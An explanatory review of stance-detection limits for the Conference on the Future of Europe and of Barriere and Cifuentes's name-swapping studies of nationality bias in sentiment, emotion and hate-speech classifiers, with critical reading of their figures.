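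Performance by language is also uncertain. Bondarenko and colleagues report that one of the baseline's two versions reached 68.5% on Italian and the other 54.9%. Such differences are unsurprising because the test had only 88 comments in Italian, and fewer than 40 each in Greek and Hungarian. The other languages on the platform had no test with neutral comments. A ministry that relied on the model could misread speakers of some languages more often than others without knowing it.

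Even a perfect classifier would describe only the people who chose to comment. According to *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), the conference reached more than 650,000 citizens digitally, about 0.15% of the EU's population, and far fewer wrote anything. Barriere and Balahur do not discuss how well the commenters represent the public, but they warn that a dataset in one language could introduce nationality or cultural bias, and they propose studying such biases in CoFE as future work. Barriere later found nationality bias in a stance model from this line of research.

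Newer language models can classify stance from an instruction alone, so they need much less labelled training data, but their results vary widely. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) lists macro-F1 scores for GPT-4 from 53.1% on a dataset about vaccines to 89.5% on one about climate change. Stance is harder to classify in conversations. In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), the best method reached only 43.8% on targets absent from the training data, and every method did worse when the target was a claim than when it was a noun phrase. This is a problem for consultations, where most proposals amount to claims about what should be done.

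*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and three other general models with Jev, a model specialised in structured decisions. On English texts, Jev matched GPT-5.6 and beat the other three. On Chinese conversations, it fell behind the stronger general models, especially in telling "favour" from "against". Li and colleagues suspect that Jev had trouble following who was replying to whom. Neither dataset resembles a European consultation. The hand-labelled CoFE comments would be a better test, but they have been public since 2023 and may be in the newer models' training data.

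## Social bias: his definition, his method and his findings

In Chile, Barriere began testing whether classifiers, including one of his own, give different results depending on which country the people mentioned in a text are from. He set out his general views on bias in Spanish in *Sesgos fantásticos* ("Fantastic biases"), where he defines a bias very broadly as a deviation from a norm or value that somebody has chosen.

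### What he means by bias

His definition covers mathematical, cognitive and cultural biases. In a linear model, the bias is the number the model outputs when all its inputs are zero. A cognitive bias is a gap between perception and reality, as in an optical illusion, and social norms are biases of a culture. Barriere doesn't consider any of these bad in themselves. People rely on biases whenever they choose the most likely option, and a language model learns faster if it starts with the frequency of each word. Those frequencies are also a bias, because Argentines and Chileans use different words.

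A bias does harm when a model relies on a non-causal correlation about a group. Barriere's main example is racial profiling. Even if one group has a higher crime rate, belonging to it does not cause a person to commit a crime, and police who stop people on that basis treat them unfairly. Similarly, most chief executives are men, but being a man does not make someone good at the job. A model can therefore learn an unfair rule even from a dataset that matches the world exactly.

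In slides for a 2024 conference talk, Barriere and Sebastián Cifuentes defined bias in decisions as "a change of decision actioned by a non-causal variable". This version is easier to test, because a researcher can change the variable and see whether the decision changes. Someone still has to judge which variables are causal. That judgment is easy for sentiment analysis, where replacing "Alexander" with "Mohamed" shouldn't make a program rate a sentence as more negative. It is harder for a program that guesses a writer's native language, because a name is reasonable evidence. Barriere accepts that fairness has no universal standard.

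As an example, he also writes that a large language model will confuse Chilean and Argentine Spanish but not Irish and Scottish English. He blames the training data, which contains far more English than any other language (about 50 times as much as French for GPT-3) and far more references to Ireland and Scotland than to Chile and Argentina. He reports no test of this claim, and it may not be true of current models.

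Most of his remedies are standard. If 90% of the training examples come from group A and 10% from group B, developers can weight them by 1/0.9 and 1/0.1 respectively, so that both groups have equal total weight. They can also train a second network to predict an applicant's gender from the first model's internal representation of a CV, and train the first model to make that prediction less accurate while still predicting who is employable. For subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, he suggests training on the full spread of annotators' answers instead of a single agreed label. He also wants researchers to consult social scientists, legislators and psychologists.

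Another remedy is to add copies of training examples with one attribute changed, so that "John is an engineer" also appears as "Jane is an engineer". Barriere, Cristian Buc and four others applied this idea to images in 2023, in *Targeted Image Data Augmentation Increases Basic Skills Captioning Robustness*. Barriere reproduces an example that starts with a picture of "a guy with a black scarf and headphones" and adds two more, one of a girl with a black scarf and one of a girl with a red scarf. Training on all three should make a model less likely to associate scarves with men or with the colour black. The technique also works for non-social associations, and Barriere gives the example of a blue lemon.

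Barriere is more cautious about training on human preferences, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. This can reduce hate speech and offensive content, but he warns that it can also make a model less universal. He doesn't explain why at length, but presumably the model learns the preferences of the people who compared the answers. He notes elsewhere in the article that people's judgements of hate speech vary with their demographic background.

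### Swapping names in real text

To measure nationality bias, Barriere and Cifuentes change the names in real sentences. The procedure begins with named entity recognition, which Barriere had earlier used to anonymise court decisions:

1. Find the sentences that mention a person, using an existing recognition program.
2. Replace the name with a common name from a particular country, chosen at random from lists covering 194 countries and about 15,000 names.
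3. Repeat this 50 times for each sentence and each country.
4. Run the classifier on the originals and on all the variants, and compare the outputs.

The sentences don't need labels, because the method compares only how the output changes. In a hand check of 100 detected names, 88 were names of people, so some swaps replace something other than a person's name.

Many earlier tests used templates such as "[name] is angry". These are easy to produce, but small changes in their wording can considerably alter the measured bias, and they don't resemble what people post online. Barriere and Cifuentes preferred text from the setting in which the classifier would work. They also tested the finished classifier, because a pre-trained model's bias scores poorly predict its behaviour after fine-tuning. *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023) instead examines nationality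 bias in pre-trained models, each trained on one of six languages. That may help to locate the origin of a bias, but a company would still need to test its own classifier.

In *Are Text Classifiers Xenophobic?*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) used tweets in ten languages, including Arabic, Polish and Turkish, to test a multilingual sentiment classifier that had more than a million downloads a month. The classifier tended to rate a tweet more positively when the name in it came from a country where people speak the tweet's language. Barriere and Cifuentes called this "AI xenophobia", in the sense of a fear of strangers.

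The disadvantage seems to depend on whether a name is foreign to the text, which goes against the simpler explanation that the classifier disfavours certain names everywhere. Barriere and Cifuentes point out the consequences for immigrants, and for anyone with a non-English name, given how widely English is used. However, they normalised the results within each language, so their chart shows which names the classifier preferred in Polish, for example, but not whether the effect was larger there than in Spanish.

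They also used English comments to test the stance model that Barriere had built with Alexandra Balahur. Men's names from the United Kingdom reduced "in favour" predictions by 3%, compared with 11% for Moroccan names and 12% for Italian ones. But British names also increased "against" predictions the most, by 13%, compared with 6% for Moroccan names, so the model did not simply treat foreign names as a sign of opposition. With Moroccan and Italian names, many of the lost "in favour" predictions changed to the third label, "other".

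### Four classifiers for English tweets

Later that year, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) ran a larger test in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*. They collected 8,891 random English tweets and applied the same procedure to four widely used classifiers, for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language.

For sentiment, they measured Δ, the probability of a positive label minus the probability of a negative one. A tweet with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20 has a Δ of 0.30. The table below gives the change in Δ, apparently in hundredths, so −1.43 would lower 0.30 to about 0.286. The other columns give the percentage change in how often the classifier predicted each label.

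| Origin of names | Change in Δ | Optimism | Anger | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −1.43 | +0.6% | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | −1.35 | −0.5% | +4.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| India | −2.70 | −6.1% | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| France | −1.58 | −5.1% | −2.5% | +10.5% | +0.1% |
| Spain | −2.46 | −13.0% | −0.4% | +6.0% | +2.7% |
| Turkey | −2.33 | −11.9% | +4.8% | +7.5% | −0.3% |
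| Morocco | −2.04 | −33.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

The percentages are relative to each label's original count, so a few tweets can greatly change the figure for a rare label. The 60.3% for Moroccan names is the increase in the number of tweets labelled as angry, not the share of all tweets that became angry. Every variant gets exactly one emotion, so the changes in the counts for each country must add up to zero, which makes it possible to estimate how common each emotion was at the start. By this estimate, anger made up about 18% of the original predictions and Moroccan names would have raised it to about 29%, which is still a large effect when changing the names should have had none.

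The hate-speech figure is much weaker evidence. Every number in that column is a multiple of 0.5%, as one would expect if the classifier had labelled only four of the original tweets as hateful. Four tweets with 50 variants each make 200 examples, so each example accounts for 0.5%. The increase of 23.5% for British names would then come from 47 extra examples among more than 20,000. Four tweets would be far too few to establish an effect, though the direction may be right. Barriere and Cifuentes conclude that names from English-speaking countries make the classifier more likely to predict hate speech, even when the prediction is wrong. If so, a moderation system might miss more of the abuse aimed at people with foreign names.

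Names from every country, including Britain, made the sentiment results more negative than those for the original tweets. Barriere and Cifuentes think this happened because the swaps produced slightly unnatural text. If a tweet about a concert names a famous singer, replacing the singer's name with a random British one makes the tweet stranger and may remove some of its enthusiasm. They argue that the comparison between countries is still fair because every country's names went into the same sentences. On that basis, the meaningful figure for India is the difference between its −2.70 and the British −1.43, which is about 1.3 hundredths.

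They also conclude that the classifiers markedly disfavour names from "less Westernized nations". The emotion results for Morocco support this, but the sentiment results fit it poorly. Spanish, Portuguese and German names all lowered Δ more than Moroccan names did, and French names did about as well as South African ones. A country's language predicts the results better, although India, where English is an official language, had the worst result in the table. The similar scores of the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their lists of common names presumably overlap.

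This overlap is part of a wider problem with using names to represent nationality. A person called Mohamed may be Moroccan, French or British, and a classifier may be reacting to the name's associations with religion or ethnicity instead of a country. The method could hardly test Barriere's own example of Chile and Argentina, since many names are common in both. It also changes the person a tweet mentions, not its author, so it doesn't directly show how classifiers treat text written by foreigners.

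### Are unfamiliar names the cause?

Barriere and Cifuentes suspected that the bias came from pre-training, in which a language model sees some names far more often than others. They tested this with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Their version hides each word in turn and takes the probability the model gives to that word, based on all the others:

perplexity score = −Σ log P(word | all the other words)

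A word with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the total, while a word with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Rare names therefore tend to raise the score.

A sentence's length and grammar also affect the score, so the researchers compared only variants of the same sentence that differed in nothing but the name. Across all countries, perplexity had a correlation of −0.14 with the probability of positive sentiment, meaning that more familiar names went with slightly more positive results. The correlation was −0.18 for British names and −0.08 for Moroccan ones.

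These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.14 means that perplexity accounts for about 2% of the variation, and even the British figure corresponds to only about 3%. Perplexity also does not explain the study's most striking result, since its correlation with anger among Moroccan names was 0.02. On their conference poster, Barriere and Cifuentes acknowledge that perplexity "does not fully explain negative bias", which seems to overstate how much it explains. Pre-training may still be the cause, for instance if the model saw Moroccan names mainly in angry or violent contexts, but perplexity would not detect that.

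Barriere and Cifuentes also compared whole tweets, after translating them into other languages with Google Translate. In English, more unexpected tweets were more likely to get a neutral label. In Basque and Maori, which they treat as unknown to the model, such tweets were more likely to get a negative label, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.35. They also describe a strong negative correlation with positive sentiment in both languages, but their table gives only −0.03 for Basque and 0.06 for Maori. Instead, the neutral label became less likely. In their poster, which has the same numbers, they claim only that predictions become more negative in unfamiliar languages, which the data supports.

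### Adapting the tests to a domain

Most real text doesn't mention anyone by name, which is a practical drawback. In *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*, Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025) found only 475 usable tweets among 8,851, and 1,101 usable comments among 20,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They therefore return to templates and try to make them more realistic, in work partly funded by Barriere's small grant for research on bias.

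They gave a generative model a template sentence and 15 texts from the target domain, and asked it to rewrite the sentence in the style of those texts while keeping its meaning and emotion. For Twitter, "[X] is angry" might become "[X] is losing it fr" ("for real"). They used three open models and two existing sets of templates, one designed for emotion and the other for toxic language. They then inserted 50 names from each of 38 countries and measured how far each country's average score was from the overall average. They compared the resulting profile of the classifier's bias with the profile from real text.

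The original templates sometimes gave a profile very different from the one real text gave. In the worst cases, the correlation between the two was 0.49 for the emotion templates and 0.24 for the toxicity templates. Quiroga and colleagues report that the rewritten templates generally came closer to the real-text profile, and they found the same for gender bias. A company with few usable texts could therefore get a better estimate from rewritten templates than from the originals.

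In their 2024 study, Barriere and Cifuentes suggested that a generative model might also solve the problem of unnatural substitutions. The 2025 work doesn't show this, because the "real text" it uses for comparison is real sentences with swapped names. If the swaps distort the results, a template that matches them well will reproduce the distortion. Testing whether unnatural substitutions distort the results would require, for example, asking people which variants seem natural or having a model choose names that suit each tweet.

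The rewriting can also introduce problems. One version of the emotion templates averaged 6.2 emojis per text, compared with 0.37 in real tweets. By an automatic measure, the rewritten sentences were only moderately similar in meaning to the originals, with averages between 0.51 and 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. Quiroga and colleagues say that human evaluation is essential but leave it for future work.

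### What this means for chat models

The classifiers in these studies are older and much smaller than current chat models. Bias is also harder to define in chat models. A classifier returns one of a few labels, so changes are easy to count, but a chat model writes a whole answer, and the name may be the user's own. If a user called Fatima asks for dinner ideas and gets Moroccan recipes, the answer may reflect a helpful guess or a stereotype, and swapping the name would not show which.

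*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) presents a newer approach, which searches for the questions most likely to produce biased answers. A language model receives examples of subjects that did or did not reveal bias in earlier rounds, then proposes a new subject and rates its potential to reveal bias from 1 to 5. The instructions leave a blank for the attribute under test, so researchers could in principle enter nationality. Earlier work had found limited bias in average chat use but more in specific domains.

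If nationality follows the same pattern, an audit of ordinary conversations could miss a serious problem in, for example, advice about job applicants. A search for the worst cases can show that a bias exists but not how often users encounter it. Neither kind of result can be converted into a figure for each country like those in the 2024 table, and the 60.3% for Moroccan names is not an estimate for any chat model.

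The name-swapping method needs only a classifier's outputs, so anyone who uses a chat model to label tweets or comments could apply it. Barriere and Cifuentes proposed further experiments in which one generative model would supply both the label and the perplexity.
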